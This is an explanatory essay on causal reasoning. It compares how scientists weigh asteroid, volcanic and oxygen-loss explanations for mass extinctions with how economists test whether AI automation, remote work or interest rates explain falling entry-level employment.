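Heat could explain why the dinosaurs died out, but not why the ammonites and plankton did, since seawater would have protected them. At least one other mechanism must have killed them.

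Darkness was long the favoured explanation for the end-Cretaceous marine extinction. Plankton at the surface use sunlight to grow, and their remains sink and feed the animals below. If plankton had stopped growing worldwide for a long time, life on the deep-sea floor should have starved. In *End-Cretaceous marine mass extinction not caused by productivity collapse*, Alegret and Thomas (2012) checked this with benthic foraminifera, single-celled organisms that live on the sea floor and depend on food from above. These suffered no significant extinction, even though many of their relatives near the surface died out. After comparing records from three oceans, Alegret and Thomas concluded that the food supply fell only moderately, and only in some regions.

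This rules out a long global famine but not a short one, which life on the sea floor might have survived. Alegret and Thomas suggest that the surface water briefly turned acid, which would have harmed plankton and ammonites with chalky shells while sparing the sea floor. That fits the pattern of extinctions, but they proposed it before the estimate of sulphur fell. Sulphur causes acid rain as well as cooling, so less sulphur would also have meant less acid.

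Acid is also a poor way to tell the two suspected causes apart, because the Deccan volcanoes released acid-forming gases too. The main difference is speed. An asteroid releases its gas at once, while eruptions spread theirs over thousands of years, which gives the ocean time to neutralise much of it. A pattern of victims can identify the mechanism that killed them, but it identifies the cause only if no other suspected cause could have triggered that mechanism strongly enough.

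### Warm water and too little oxygen

The end-Permian extinction provides a stronger test of selectivity, because researchers calculated who should have died before comparing the answer with the fossils. Penn, Deutsch and colleagues (2018), in *Temperature-dependent hypoxia explains biogeography and severity of end-Permian marine mass extinction*, tested whether warming and a loss of oxygen could explain the deaths at sea. Warm water holds less oxygen, and it also makes cold-blooded animals use oxygen faster. The team combined these effects in a single number, the Metabolic Index:

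index = A × pO₂ ÷ exp[−(E/k) × (1/T − 1/T₀)]

pO₂ is the oxygen pressure in the water, T is its temperature, T₀ is a reference temperature (both in kelvin) and k is a physical constant. A describes how well a species tolerates low oxygen, and E describes how steeply its need for oxygen rises with temperature. An index of 1 means that the water supplies just enough oxygen for an animal at rest. Most animals need about 1.5 to 7 times that amount to feed and breed.

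Suppose a species needs an index of 3 and lives where the index is 4.5. If warming raises its need for oxygen by half and the water loses 40% of its oxygen, the index falls to 1.8 (4.5 × 0.6 ÷ 1.5). An individual could survive at rest, but the population would die out.

Penn and colleagues took the values of A and E from 61 living species and put imaginary animals with similar traits into a simulated Permian ocean. They added enough greenhouse gas to match the warming recorded in fossils. The surface water warmed by about 11°C in the region covered by those fossils, and the ocean lost about 76% of its oxygen.

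The simulation predicted that extinction would be worse towards the poles. Tropical species already lived in warm water with little oxygen, so they could survive when such water spread, but polar species had nowhere colder to go. According to Stanford University's *What caused Earth's biggest mass extinction?*, most palaeontologists had believed that the tropics suffered especially badly. The prediction was therefore risky, and would be more impressive if correct than one that everybody expected.

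Fossils from around the world matched the prediction. On average, about 65% of marine genera (groups of closely related species) died out, and the loss rose by about 20% from the tropics to high latitudes, where it reached at least 75%. The rival mechanisms predict the opposite pattern. In the same simulation, plankton growth fell most at low latitudes, so starvation should have hit the tropics harder than the poles. Acid should also have hit the tropics harder. Polar water is naturally more corrosive, so species that could not tolerate acid would already have been living in the tropics, with nowhere to escape to.

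In an average region, 93% of genera disappeared, including some that survived elsewhere. The simulation produced a loss of 67%, or about 72% of what the fossils show, with a range of 53% to 92%. Acid may account for some of the rest, since animal groups worse at controlling their body chemistry lost about 10% more genera than others. But the death of heavily shelled animals is not a clear sign of acid, because they would have done badly anyway. The simulated warming and oxygen loss removed nearly all the habitat of the scallop and the cold-water coral in the sample.

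The weakest assumption is that animals 252 million years ago tolerated heat and low oxygen much as living ones do. Penn and colleagues give it some support by showing that the main groups they sampled have similar ranges of tolerance today, and that animals with almost all the combinations of traits could have lived somewhere in the Permian ocean. Their result makes warming and oxygen loss the best-supported explanation of how most marine animals died. It does not test whether the Siberian sills released enough gas, because the team chose the amount of gas to fit the known warming.

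### How AI could cost beginners their jobs

In the jobs case, the most obvious mechanism is that AI does the routine work employers used to give to beginners. Records of what people use AI for measure the dose better than AI exposure does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts people's requests to the AI model Claude by occupation and separates automation, in which Claude does the task, from complementary use, in which it helps someone do the task.

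The researchers entered automation, complementary use and total use into one regression to see which best predicted the change in employment since November 2022. The table gives the change associated with an additional standard deviation of each kind of use, roughly the difference between an average occupation and one in the top sixth.

| Age | Automation | Complementary use | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|
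| 22–25 | −0.098 | +0.016 | −0.029 |
| 26–30 | −0.036 | +0.010 | 0.000 |
| 41–49 | −0.008 | +0.024 | −0.020 |
| 50 and over | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.037 |

Among workers aged 22–25, one standard deviation more automation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. Neither complementary use nor total use had a clear association in this group. Later data on use gave a similar result for automation (−0.084). Automation seems to matter more than total use, just as one part of the Siberian lava seems to have mattered more than the total amount.

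This is the best evidence in the payroll study that AI itself is doing harm, because there is no obvious reason for the other suspected causes to vary with how people use Claude. But the index covers only one company's AI and relies on Claude to classify the requests. It also describes occupations rather than employers, so it can't show that the firms that stopped hiring beginners were the ones using AI. Tasks that are easy to hand to AI may also be easy to standardise or send abroad, in which case some of the lost jobs might have gone anyway.

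Other comparisons weaken the case for the technology slump and the Section 174 tax change. The fall in employment is almost the same when the researchers exclude computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they exclude technology firms. If either cause explained most of the fall, it should have shrunk much more.

### Why the youngest workers lose most

The loss is concentrated among workers aged 22–25, which fits the idea that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than experience. But the age pattern by itself is weak evidence, because any slowdown in hiring hurts people leaving college before it hurts people who already have jobs.

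Since 2022, the US labour market has been "low hire, low fire": hiring has fallen across all ages, and so has the rate at which workers leave their jobs. Young workers' departures from highly exposed jobs dropped by as much as their departures from the least exposed ones, or by more, so a wave of layoffs can't explain the gap.

A general slowdown could produce the difference between exposed and less exposed jobs without any effect from AI. Exposed occupations more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. Suppose an exposed occupation and a less exposed one each have 100 workers aged 22–25. Every year the exposed occupation must hire 40 people to replace those who leave or turn 26, while the other must hire 25, because many of its workers started as teenagers. If both cut hiring by a fifth, the exposed occupation loses eight young workers and the other loses five.

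Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms cut the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs by more than this difference can explain. They also find a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree, and among workers aged 18–21, whose hiring patterns are more alike across occupations. A general slowdown is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the sample of 18–21-year-olds is small and its figures fluctuate. A slowdown could still have increased AI's effect, since employers who are hiring few people can more easily do without beginners.

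### Education as a confounder or a channel

The researchers tested several rival causes by adding controls, which means comparing occupations that are alike in some other respect. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The 95% ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Control | Difference in growth | Approximate 95% range |
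|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 | −0.25 to −0.11 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −0.178 | −0.26 to −0.10 |
| Remote work | −0.152 | −0.24 to −0.06 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −0.091 | −0.19 to +0.01 |
| All three | −0.080 | −0.19 to +0.03 |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the estimate, controlling for remote work changes it slightly, and controlling for education halves it. With all three controls, the estimate is no longer statistically significant, but its range includes both zero and the original estimate, so the result does not show that AI had no effect.

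How to read the education result depends on what the share of graduates stands for. It may be a confounder. The pandemic disrupted the schooling of people who are now in their early twenties, and if they learned less, employers might hire fewer of them for jobs that require a degree. Those jobs also tend to have high AI exposure, so without the control, the effects of poor schooling would look like effects of AI. In that case, −0.091 is the better estimate.

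Education may instead be part of how AI does harm. If AI is best at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, it should do the most harm in jobs that need a degree. Comparing only jobs with similar shares of graduates would then remove some of the effect the researchers want to measure. A geologist would make the same mistake by comparing only seas that had lost equal amounts of oxygen. The Siberian gas would seem to have killed almost nothing, because most of its victims died from the loss of oxygen. If education does play this role, −0.179 is the better estimate.

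Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two figures as the ends of a range. That is reasonable if education plays both roles, but the true effect of AI could still lie outside the range if there is another confounder. The control is also less precise than it looks, because few pairs of occupations have the same level of education but very different AI exposure. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

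In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the jobs most exposed to AI shrank and the least exposed grew. The effects of pandemic schooling on graduate jobs can't explain that difference. Where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall, and AI exposure made much less difference. Something besides AI may be hurting young graduates, but these jobs also vary less in their exposure, which would make an effect of AI harder to see.

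### The dispute over remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work explains much of what other researchers have attributed to AI, because beginners are harder to supervise and train at a distance. They cite research in which software engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback than those who did not.

Software developers rank near the top for both AI exposure and remote work, and electricians rank near the bottom for both. Across all occupations, the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

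Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they considered AI and remote work separately, an increase of two standard deviations in either one predicted a drop of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both into one regression, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

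They also have evidence about the dose. Employers that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than similar employers that had not. This measures what employers did, whereas exposure measures only what they could have done. The comparison could still be confounded, because employers chose whether to offer remote work, and those that did may also have adopted AI sooner.

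The timing partly supports them. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But remote work had become common two years before the decline began. The pandemic hiring boom may explain the delay, if firms desperate for staff took on beginners despite the difficulty of training them.

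Brynjolfsson and colleagues reach a different result with the same measure of remote work, which Lambert and Schindler shared with them. In the payroll data, accounting for remote work reduces the gap only from −0.179 to −0.152. They then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hiring.

The studies may disagree because they use different data. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records. They also define beginners differently, Lambert and Schindler by the seniority of the job and Brynjolfsson and colleagues by the worker's age. A 40-year-old who changes career and takes a junior post therefore counts as a beginner only in Lambert and Schindler's study.

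When two causes are this closely correlated, a regression tends to favour the one measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler simulated this and found that the AI measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result. Their simulation covers random errors, but it doesn't settle whether a fixed score for what AI could do becomes systematically misleading as employers adopt AI at different speeds.

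Occupations with high exposure to one cause and low exposure to the other are more informative. Bank tellers and receptionists can rarely work from home, but AI could do much of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that among jobs that can rarely be done from home, employment of young workers also grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. Remote work can't easily explain that, although some clerical jobs may have been shrinking for older reasons, such as online banking.

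Neither team claims to have ruled out the other's proposed cause. Lambert and Schindler say that their findings apply only to the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, and that AI could still have large effects on jobs. If remote work is the main cause, firms could bring back many entry-level jobs by learning to train beginners remotely, but better training would help much less where AI already does the beginner's work.

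## Modelling the world with one cause removed

Once researchers know how a cause does harm, they can try to calculate what would have happened without it. In a forward model, they assume that each cause released a certain amount of dust or gas, calculate the effect, and then repeat the calculation with one cause left out. In an inverse model, they start from the effect, such as the chemistry of old sediment, and search for causes that could have produced it.

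The gardener with the dead tomatoes could work forwards by looking up how much frost a tomato plant can stand and calculating how many plants that night's cold would have killed by itself. Or she could work backwards from the number of dead plants to how cold it must have been. Working backwards is harder, because a mild frost with a lot of weedkiller can kill as many plants as a hard frost alone.

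### Dinosaur habitat with and without the asteroid

For *Asteroid impact, not volcanism, caused the end-Cretaceous dinosaur extinction*, Chiarenza's team used a climate model to calculate temperature and rainfall across the late Cretaceous world. The team then used the simulated climate at sites where collectors have found fossils of nine dinosaur groups to estimate which conditions suited each group. Finally, it changed the simulated climate and measured how much suitable habitat remained.

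| Simulated change | Average land temperature | Dinosaur habitat left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5°C | 100% |
| 5% less sunlight (extreme volcanic cooling or a very mild impact) | 1.8°C | 24% |
| 10% less sunlight (low estimate for the impact) | −12.2°C | 0.4% |
| 20% less sunlight (high estimate for the impact) | −55°C | None |
| Carbon dioxide doubled by the Deccan eruptions | 16.2°C | More than before |
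| Carbon dioxide tripled by the Deccan eruptions | 20.2°C | More than before |

These runs keep sunlight low for centuries, but a real impact winter would be temporary. The team therefore also simulated the impact as a burst of particles with 100 times the effect of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. The average global temperature fell from 18.6°C to −17.9°C in the three coldest years. With carbon dioxide from the Deccan eruptions added, the temperature fell from 21.3°C to −12.9°C. The dinosaurs' habitat nearly disappeared in both cases, though the climate recovered about ten years sooner with the extra carbon dioxide. In this model, the dinosaurs survive if the asteroid is removed but not if the volcanoes are.

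The result depends heavily on the levels of dimming the team chose. The last habitat disappears between 10% and 15% dimming, so volcanoes that could dim the sun that much would have been just as deadly as the asteroid. The team argues that they couldn't, because sulphur particles fall out of the upper atmosphere within years and the eruptions would have had to replace them almost constantly. Even the run with 5% dimming probably overstates the volcanoes' effect. It cools the planet by 7.5°C, while an earlier study estimated that eruptions of this size could cool it by at most 4.5°C.

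The volcanic cooling still does harm in the model. The 24% in the table uses the team's loosest definition of suitable habitat, and a stricter one leaves only 4%. With a second method of modelling habitat, about half of the best habitat survives. The warming roughly doubled the best habitat by the first method and increased it by about 30% by the second. Both methods show the same direction for each effect, which is enough to compare the two causes but not to measure the volcanoes' effect precisely.

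The simulated winter doesn't rely on the old, high estimate of the asteroid's sulphur. Pinatubo put 18 or 19 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. A hundred times that amount contains about 0.9 billion tonnes of sulphur, far below even the reduced estimate of 67 billion tonnes for the impact. Nobody knows how much of the asteroid's sulphur reached the stratosphere.

### Five possible histories of volcanic gas

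Hull and colleagues used a forward model to find out when the Deccan eruptions released their gas. They compiled ancient temperatures from marine sediments, shells and fossil leaves, which show that the world warmed by about 2°C late in the Cretaceous and cooled again before the impact. They then tested five possible histories of the gas release in LOSCAR, a carbon-cycle model that divides the atmosphere, oceans and sea-floor sediment into large boxes and tracks the carbon moving between them.

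The table shows how far, on average, each simulated history was from the recorded temperatures. The third column counts only the part of the record that falls outside the range between a low and a high gas total. The fourth assumes the high total.

| History of the gas | Share released before the impact | Mismatch, allowing a range of totals | Mismatch, high total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly early | 87% | 0.25°C | 0.46°C |
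| Half early, half after the impact | 50% | 0.21°C | 0.35°C |
| Four pulses, one just before the impact | 55% | 0.45°C | 0.59°C |
| Mostly after the impact | 13% | 0.45°C | 0.61°C |
| Evenly spread | About 50% | 0.29°C | 0.40°C |

Hull and colleagues accept only the first two histories. In both, a major release of gas lasted from about 358,000 to about 218,000 years before the impact, which left time for the climate to cool again. In three of the five histories, roughly half the gas came out before the impact, so the timing of that half matters as much as its size.

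The case against an even spread is weaker than the case against the other two rejected histories. If the total amount of gas is high, an even spread fits the temperatures better than the "mostly early" history does. Hull and colleagues reject it because the simulated warming continues until the impact, by which time the real climate had already cooled, and because it matches the carbon isotopes poorly. Rejecting it is fair, because a curve can have the wrong shape even when its average error is small.

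In the best fit, half of the gas was released after the impact, yet the record shows no sudden warming then. The researchers attribute this to the death of the plankton. Living plankton built their shells from calcium carbonate and carried it to the sea floor when they died. With most of them gone, more calcium carbonate stayed in the water, where it helped the ocean absorb carbon dioxide.

Hull and colleagues first adjusted this biological change until it fitted the data. In every run, they set the amount of organic carbon sinking from the surface to halve at the moment of impact, so the model can't test whether the impact caused this collapse. Their evidence for the cause comes from fossils. More than 90% of planktonic foraminifera species disappear at the impact layer, and the researchers found no general rise in marine extinctions during the earlier warming.

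Sprain's team had already raised the possibility that much of the gas escaped before the lava erupted. If a large pulse of lava erupted just before the impact, as Schoene's team argues, Hull's results require a lag of several hundred thousand years between the gas and the lava. Sprain told Science News that volcanologists are still studying why there might be such a lag.

### Working backwards from the sediment

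Cox and Keller (2023), in *A Bayesian inversion for emissions and export productivity across the end-Cretaceous boundary*, used the same carbon-cycle model but searched in the opposite direction. They let four quantities vary between 67 and 65 million years ago, rather than trying a few histories of gas emissions. The four quantities were carbon dioxide emissions, sulphur dioxide emissions, export productivity (the amount of organic carbon that sinks from the surface to the deep sea), and how much of that carbon turned back into carbon dioxide in the water.

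They looked for histories that would reproduce the chemistry of foraminifera shells from three deep-sea cores. Oxygen isotopes in the shells vary with temperature, and carbon isotopes reflect how carbon moved between the air, living things and the ocean.

There are far too many possible histories to try them all, so Cox and Keller used a Markov chain Monte Carlo search. The computer starts with a guess, runs the model and scores the result. It then makes a small random change to the guess and scores it again. In the standard version of the method, the rule for accepting the change is:

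chance of accepting = plausibility of the new history ÷ plausibility of the current one

If the new history is more plausible, the computer always accepts it. If it is half as plausible, the computer accepts it half the time. Sometimes accepting a less plausible history keeps the search from getting stuck on the first decent answer. After many steps, the search has spent most of its time among the most plausible histories, so the spread of accepted histories shows how uncertain the answer is.

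Cox and Keller ran more than 300,000 scenarios on 128 processors, which shared their better solutions during the run. Science News' *New computer analysis hints volcanism killed the dinosaurs, not an asteroid* reports that this cut about a year of computing to a few days.

In the resulting histories, carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide rise and fall separately, and there is no clear burst of either gas at the K–Pg boundary. Export productivity falls in two steps and recovers slowly. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Constraining Emissions Scenarios at the Cretaceous/Paleogene Boundary* (Cox and Keller, 2021), it fell to about 40% of its original level over 500,000 years.

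Dartmouth College's press release, *Study removes human bias from debate over dinosaurs' demise* (2023), estimates that the Deccan eruptions released up to 9.3 trillion tons of sulphur and 10.4 trillion tons of carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide figure may be mislabelled. According to the release, fossil-fuel emissions of 16 billion tons a year would take a few thousand years to match the Deccan total, but at that rate 10.4 trillion tons would take only 650 years. If the 10.4 trillion tons is carbon alone, it makes about 38 trillion tons of carbon dioxide, which would take 2,400 years. It would also be close to the high total Hull's team used, 9.5 trillion tonnes of carbon.

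The model can't establish the release's further claim that these gases alone could have been enough to trigger the extinction. It contains no species, and Cox and Keller let export productivity vary separately instead of calculating it from the gases. Their result shows that volcanic gas, together with a collapse in productivity, can reproduce the record, but not that the gas caused the collapse. The release itself names the asteroid as the cause of a steep drop in deep-sea organic carbon around the time of the impact.

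Cox (2024), in a master's thesis with the same title as the paper, concludes more narrowly that, to the extent that the impact killed the dinosaurs, it did not do so directly through the carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide it released. It could still have killed them through dust, soot, heat or darkness.

### Four checks on a model

**Does the model include the mechanism that matters?** In Science News, Clay Tabor, a climate scientist at the University of Connecticut, criticized Cox and Keller's work for leaving out the soot and dust. Chiarenza's simulations include dimming but not chemical effects such as acid rain. That omission matters less to their conclusion about the asteroid, because the simulated cold alone removes the dinosaurs' habitat.

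Hull and colleagues compared their simulations with the temperature record in steps of 20,000 years, which are too long to reveal a brief event. An impact winter that made the world 36°C colder for ten years would lower the average for one step by only about 0.02°C. Their best simulation differs from the recorded temperature by ten times that much.

Hull's team had also included the asteroid's gas in its LOSCAR runs. Even with the old, high estimate of the asteroid's sulphur, the gas had a negligible effect on the modelled climate. Cox and Keller used the same model, so they would probably have found no burst of gas at the boundary whether or not the asteroid released one. The absence of a burst is therefore very weak evidence against the impact (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Tabor adds that the asteroid's release could have been devastating even if it was smaller than the volcanoes',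 because it was almost instant.

The answer may depend on the starting assumptions, which modellers call priors. Hull's team considered only five histories, so the true one may not be among them. Cox and Keller avoided that problem by assuming very little, but Cox says in the press release that, without stronger priors, their model "could have technically run completely wild". Cox takes comfort that its results were physically plausible.

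The choice of data is an assumption too. Sierra Petersen, who led the Antarctic shell study, told Science News that oxygen isotopes also change with the composition of seawater, so a different kind of temperature record would probably produce a different history of gas. Choices like these can change the result even when researchers use the same model. Cox and Keller's 2021 version put most of the gas after the boundary, whereas the best-fitting of Hull's five histories put only half of it there. If most of the gas came after the boundary, it is harder to blame for an extinction at the boundary.

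**Has the model reproduced a case that it was not fitted to?** Crocodiles are a good test of the habitat models because they survived. *Climatic niche conservatism shapes the macroevolution, extinction, and survivorship of crocodile-line archosaurs* applied similar impact and Deccan scenarios to crocodiles and their extinct relatives. It found that their suitable habitat returned to nearly its earlier extent in the first few million years after the impact, and that fossils from that time fit a recovery from tropical refuges. A stricter test is whether the simulated winter leaves habitat for crocodiles but none for dinosaurs. If it removes both habitats, something other than climate must explain why only one group died out.

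### No adequate model of jobs without AI

An equivalent model for the jobs case would simulate US employment since 2022 once with AI and once without, keeping interest rates, tax rules and remote work the same. No published model appears to do this in enough detail to show how many entry-level jobs AI has removed.

Ahn and Carollo (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, made the nearest attempt in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*. Using a monthly household survey, they estimated each unemployed person's chance of finding a job from their age, sex, education, the number of vacancies in their occupation, AI exposure, and AI adoption (based on how many job advertisements asked for AI skills). They then subtracted the two AI terms to get an "AI-purged" chance for each person.

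The gap between people with good and bad prospects has widened since 2023, and most of the widening disappears when the AI terms are removed. Ahn and Carollo entered this result into a model in which unemployment rises when job seekers can't easily move to where the vacancies are. The model implies that AI has raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 to 0.15 percentage points. They also separated long-term trends in job loss and job finding from the business cycle, which gave a rise of about 0.2 points, or two people in every thousand in the labour force, "albeit with considerable uncertainty".

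The AI-purged figures do not describe an economy without AI, because subtracting the AI terms leaves everything else unchanged. Without AI, wages would be different and some jobs that AI created would not exist. Ahn and Carollo also estimated the AI terms only from data since 2023. People in exposed occupations may take longer to find work partly because skilled jobs take longer to fill, so the subtraction probably removes some differences that AI did not cause. The second approach handles this better because it takes earlier trends into account. Neither approach covers the harm in question, though, since a graduate who takes a warehouse job because no firm will hire a junior analyst is not counted as unemployed.

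Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, broke down the fall since July 2023 in the rate at which people leave unemployment. Workers with low AI exposure accounted for about half of the fall, and highly exposed workers with a strong attachment to the labour force accounted for at most a third. That third does not measure AI's share, because exposed workers would have lost some ground in a general slowdown anyway, and AI could have hurt less exposed workers indirectly if people it displaced began to compete for their jobs. The exposure scores also date from 2020, before ChatGPT.

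Other researchers have modelled whole economies to project AI's future effects. In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, Wang and Wong (2026) compare economies with and without AI in a model calibrated to US data. They project that AI will triple productivity and reduce employment by 23%, with half of the job loss in the first five years. But the same plausible settings can lead to more than one path, so they don't by themselves determine how much harm to expect by a given year. The model also does not reconstruct the years since 2022.

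*Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, also simulates the years ahead. It starts with tax records linked to surveys of firms, in which exposed workers gained on average relative to others. This is compatible with the payroll study's results, because beginners can lose even when exposed workers gain on average. But a model fitted only to the average would miss the harm the payroll study measured.

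A backward-looking model would also have to estimate what the other causes did by themselves, and economists know this only roughly. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used data from 2000 to 2019 to estimate how strongly employment in 300 industries responds to unexpected changes in interest rates, then checked those estimates against what happened after the 2022 rate rises. Total employment in the most sensitive fifth of industries grew about 3.3 percentage points less than in the rest. This is the expected direction, but with a standard error of 1.9 points, the data are also compatible with no difference. If past responses predict recent ones this loosely, a simulation of the economy without AI will be at least as uncertain.

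Climate modellers have an advantage because sunlight warms the ocean by the same physical laws today as in the Cretaceous, whereas employers can change how they respond to economic conditions. A firm that expects AI to do junior work soon may react to higher interest rates by cutting junior posts first, which it would not have done in 2005. A model fitted to earlier decades would then predict too few job losses from higher interest rates, and researchers would attribute the rest to AI, although neither cause alone would have produced those extra losses.

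Researchers could test such a model on workers for whom AI has so far made little visible difference, such as experienced staff and young people in less exposed jobs. They would fit it to data from before ChatGPT's release, enter the actual interest rates and other conditions since then, and check whether it predicts these workers' employment. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust its estimate of how many beginners would have had jobs without AI.

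## Finding cases where one cause acted without the other

Researchers can sometimes find real cases where one cause was absent, instead of having to simulate its absence. If the gardener can find a village that had frost but no weedkiller, and another that had weedkiller but no frost, she can see what each does alone. Geologists similarly look for eruptions and impacts that happened separately. They have to include the harmless ones, because a sample of only deadly eruptions would make all eruptions look deadly.

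### Eruptions alone and impacts alone

Green, Renne and Keller (2022), in *Continental flood basalts drive Phanerozoic extinctions*, compared eruptions, impacts and extinctions over roughly the past 540 million years. The table shows some of the best-known cases. Its figures are rounded, and the lava volumes are rough because much of the rock has eroded. The Siberian volume comes from *Destruction and regrowth of lithospheric mantle beneath large igneous provinces*.

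| Event | Size | Million years ago | Known causes present | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian Traps | 1–2 million km³ of lava | 252 | Eruption | End-Permian, the most severe known |
| Manicouagan, Canada | Crater 100 km wide | 215 | Impact | None significant |
| Central Atlantic province | 2–3 million km³ | 201 | Eruption | End-Triassic mass extinction |
| Paraná–Etendeka, South America and Africa | Over 1 million km³ | 134 | Eruption | None significant |
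| Deccan Traps and Chicxulub | At least 0.5 million km³; crater 180 km wide | 66 | Both | End-Cretaceous mass extinction |
| Popigai, Russia | Crater 100 km wide | 36 | Impact | None significant |

Geologists once suspected the Manicouagan impact of causing the end-Triassic extinction. Better dating showed that the impact happened about 14 million years before the extinction, and the rock layers that contain its debris show no significant extinction. Popigai and Chesapeake Bay, the two largest known impacts of the past 66 million years, also seem to have caused no significant extinction.

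These craters are weak evidence about Chicxulub because they are all much smaller. If all craters had the same shape, one 180 kilometres wide would have nearly six times the volume of one 100 kilometres wide. A better comparison would be an impact as large as Chicxulub with no eruption at the time, but nobody has found one.

### Fast eruptions and severe extinctions

With so many eruptions and extinctions on record, some would coincide by chance. Green and colleagues calculated how many. They took the dates of the boundaries between geological stages, which geologists define by changes in the fossils, and the dates of the known eruptions. Each date is uncertain, so the team treated it as a spread of probability over time and measured how far each pair of spreads overlapped:

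overlap = ∫ p(t) × q(t) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density for the boundary falling at time t, and q(t) is the corresponding density for the eruption. The team added up the overlaps for all pairs, then placed the boundaries at random 100 million times to see how often a random placement gave a larger total.

Chance reproduced the observed overlap between eruptions and extinctions about once in 16,400 attempts. Without the five volcanic provinces that coincide with mass extinctions, it still did so only about once in 9,800, so the eruptions also coincide with lesser extinctions more often than expected by chance. Impacts coincided with extinctions more often than expected only when Chicxulub was included.

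Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the link between eruptions and extinctions, but volcanic gas may not have caused all the damage. The plume of hot rock that feeds a flood basalt can lift the land above it by about a kilometre and drain shallow seas. Some marine species may have died out because they lost their habitat.

Green and colleagues then asked whether worse eruptions go with worse extinctions. Earlier researchers had found little relation between the total volume of lava and the severity of the extinction. Green's team divided the volume by the duration to get an average eruption rate, and for the best-dated provinces on land this gave a nearly straight line:

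extinction (% of genera) = 4.7 + 21.0 × eruption rate (km³ a year)

The fit is very close (r² = 0.956, where 1 would be perfect). The line predicts a loss of 40.3 ± 5.1% for the Deccan eruptions, and the actual loss was 41.9%. Taken at face value, this means the eruptions would have caused nearly the whole extinction even if the asteroid had missed.

That conclusion is much less secure than the fit suggests. Judging from the published statistics, the line is based on only seven provinces. The Deccan is presumably one of them, because it is among the best dated. If so, the end-Cretaceous extinction was used to fit the line that is supposed to predict it.

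The prediction also depends on how much lava is assumed to have erupted. The line gives 40.3% only for an eruption rate of about 1.7 cubic kilometres a year. Hull's team estimates 500,000 cubic kilometres over 710,000 years, or 0.7 a year, and for that rate the same line gives about 20%. Refitting the line with the lower rate would move it, but the close match with the actual loss depends heavily on the choice of volume.

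Undersea eruptions don't fit the pattern. The Ontong Java and Kerguelen plateaus contain more lava than any province on land, yet they coincide with milder extinctions. Green and colleagues think the weight of the water kept gas in the magma, and cite an estimate that magma under a kilometre of water releases only a sixth as much sulphur dioxide. That is a good reason to set these eruptions aside, but doing so leaves fewer cases to learn from.

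With so few cases, several explanations can fit equally well. Green's team thinks the eruption rate matters most. Burgess's team thinks the deadliest provinces were those whose magma spread through gas-rich sediment. *Thermal erosion of cratonic lithosphere as a potential trigger for mass-extinction* points instead to the plate underneath, because the provinces with severe extinctions erupted through very old continental rock. These explanations largely agree about the Siberian Traps and the Central Atlantic province but disagree about the Deccan, which erupted quickly and through old rock, with few intrusions into sediment. The other cases therefore give no clear guidance on the Deccan, which is the case geologists most want to explain.

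### Why the end-Permian extinction can't settle the argument

The Siberian Traps show that eruptions can cause a mass extinction without an asteroid, since no one has confirmed an impact at the time. This doesn't show that the Deccan eruptions also caused one, because they may not have been severe enough.

Henehan and Witts make this objection to Green's team and offer a closer comparison. About 56 million years ago, volcanism in the North Atlantic released around 10 trillion tonnes of carbon, and the world warmed quickly. Shell-building plankton had changed the ocean's chemistry before both this volcanism and the Deccan eruptions. Marine life escaped large-scale extinction, apart from some single-celled organisms on the deep-sea floor.

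That is about as much carbon as Hull's team used for its high estimate of the Deccan total (9.5 trillion tonnes), but there was no asteroid impact like Chicxulub. The event is geologists' closest comparison to the Deccan eruptions without the asteroid, and it suggests that the carbon alone would not have caused a mass extinction at sea. It is weaker evidence about the effects of sulphur or about what happened on land.

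In their reply, Green and colleagues repeated their test using only the past 190 million years, and the link held even when they left out the Deccan eruptions. But most of the boundaries in this test mark fairly small changes in the fossils, and the team concedes that fast eruptions are rare in this period. The result supports the view that eruptions kept disturbing life after the plankton evolved, but it doesn't show that they could still cause a mass extinction. The team also says that a correlation across many events can't establish the cause of any one of them.

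Even a perfect set of single-cause cases would show only what each cause does alone. Burgess and colleagues think the extinction might have been smaller if either the Deccan eruptions or the asteroid impact had happened without the other.

### A natural experiment with a coding assistant

Economists have a great advantage here, because thousands of firms have adopted AI at different times while facing the same interest rates. But firms choose when to adopt it. A firm that buys AI may be growing, cutting costs or better managed, and any of these could affect its hiring.

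A natural experiment can get round this, because something unrelated to the outcome determines who is exposed to a cause and when. Suppose a van delivers weedkiller to each street in the gardener's village on a date fixed the previous year. Some streets get theirs before the frost and others after it, regardless of how damp their gardens are, so she can compare the streets fairly.

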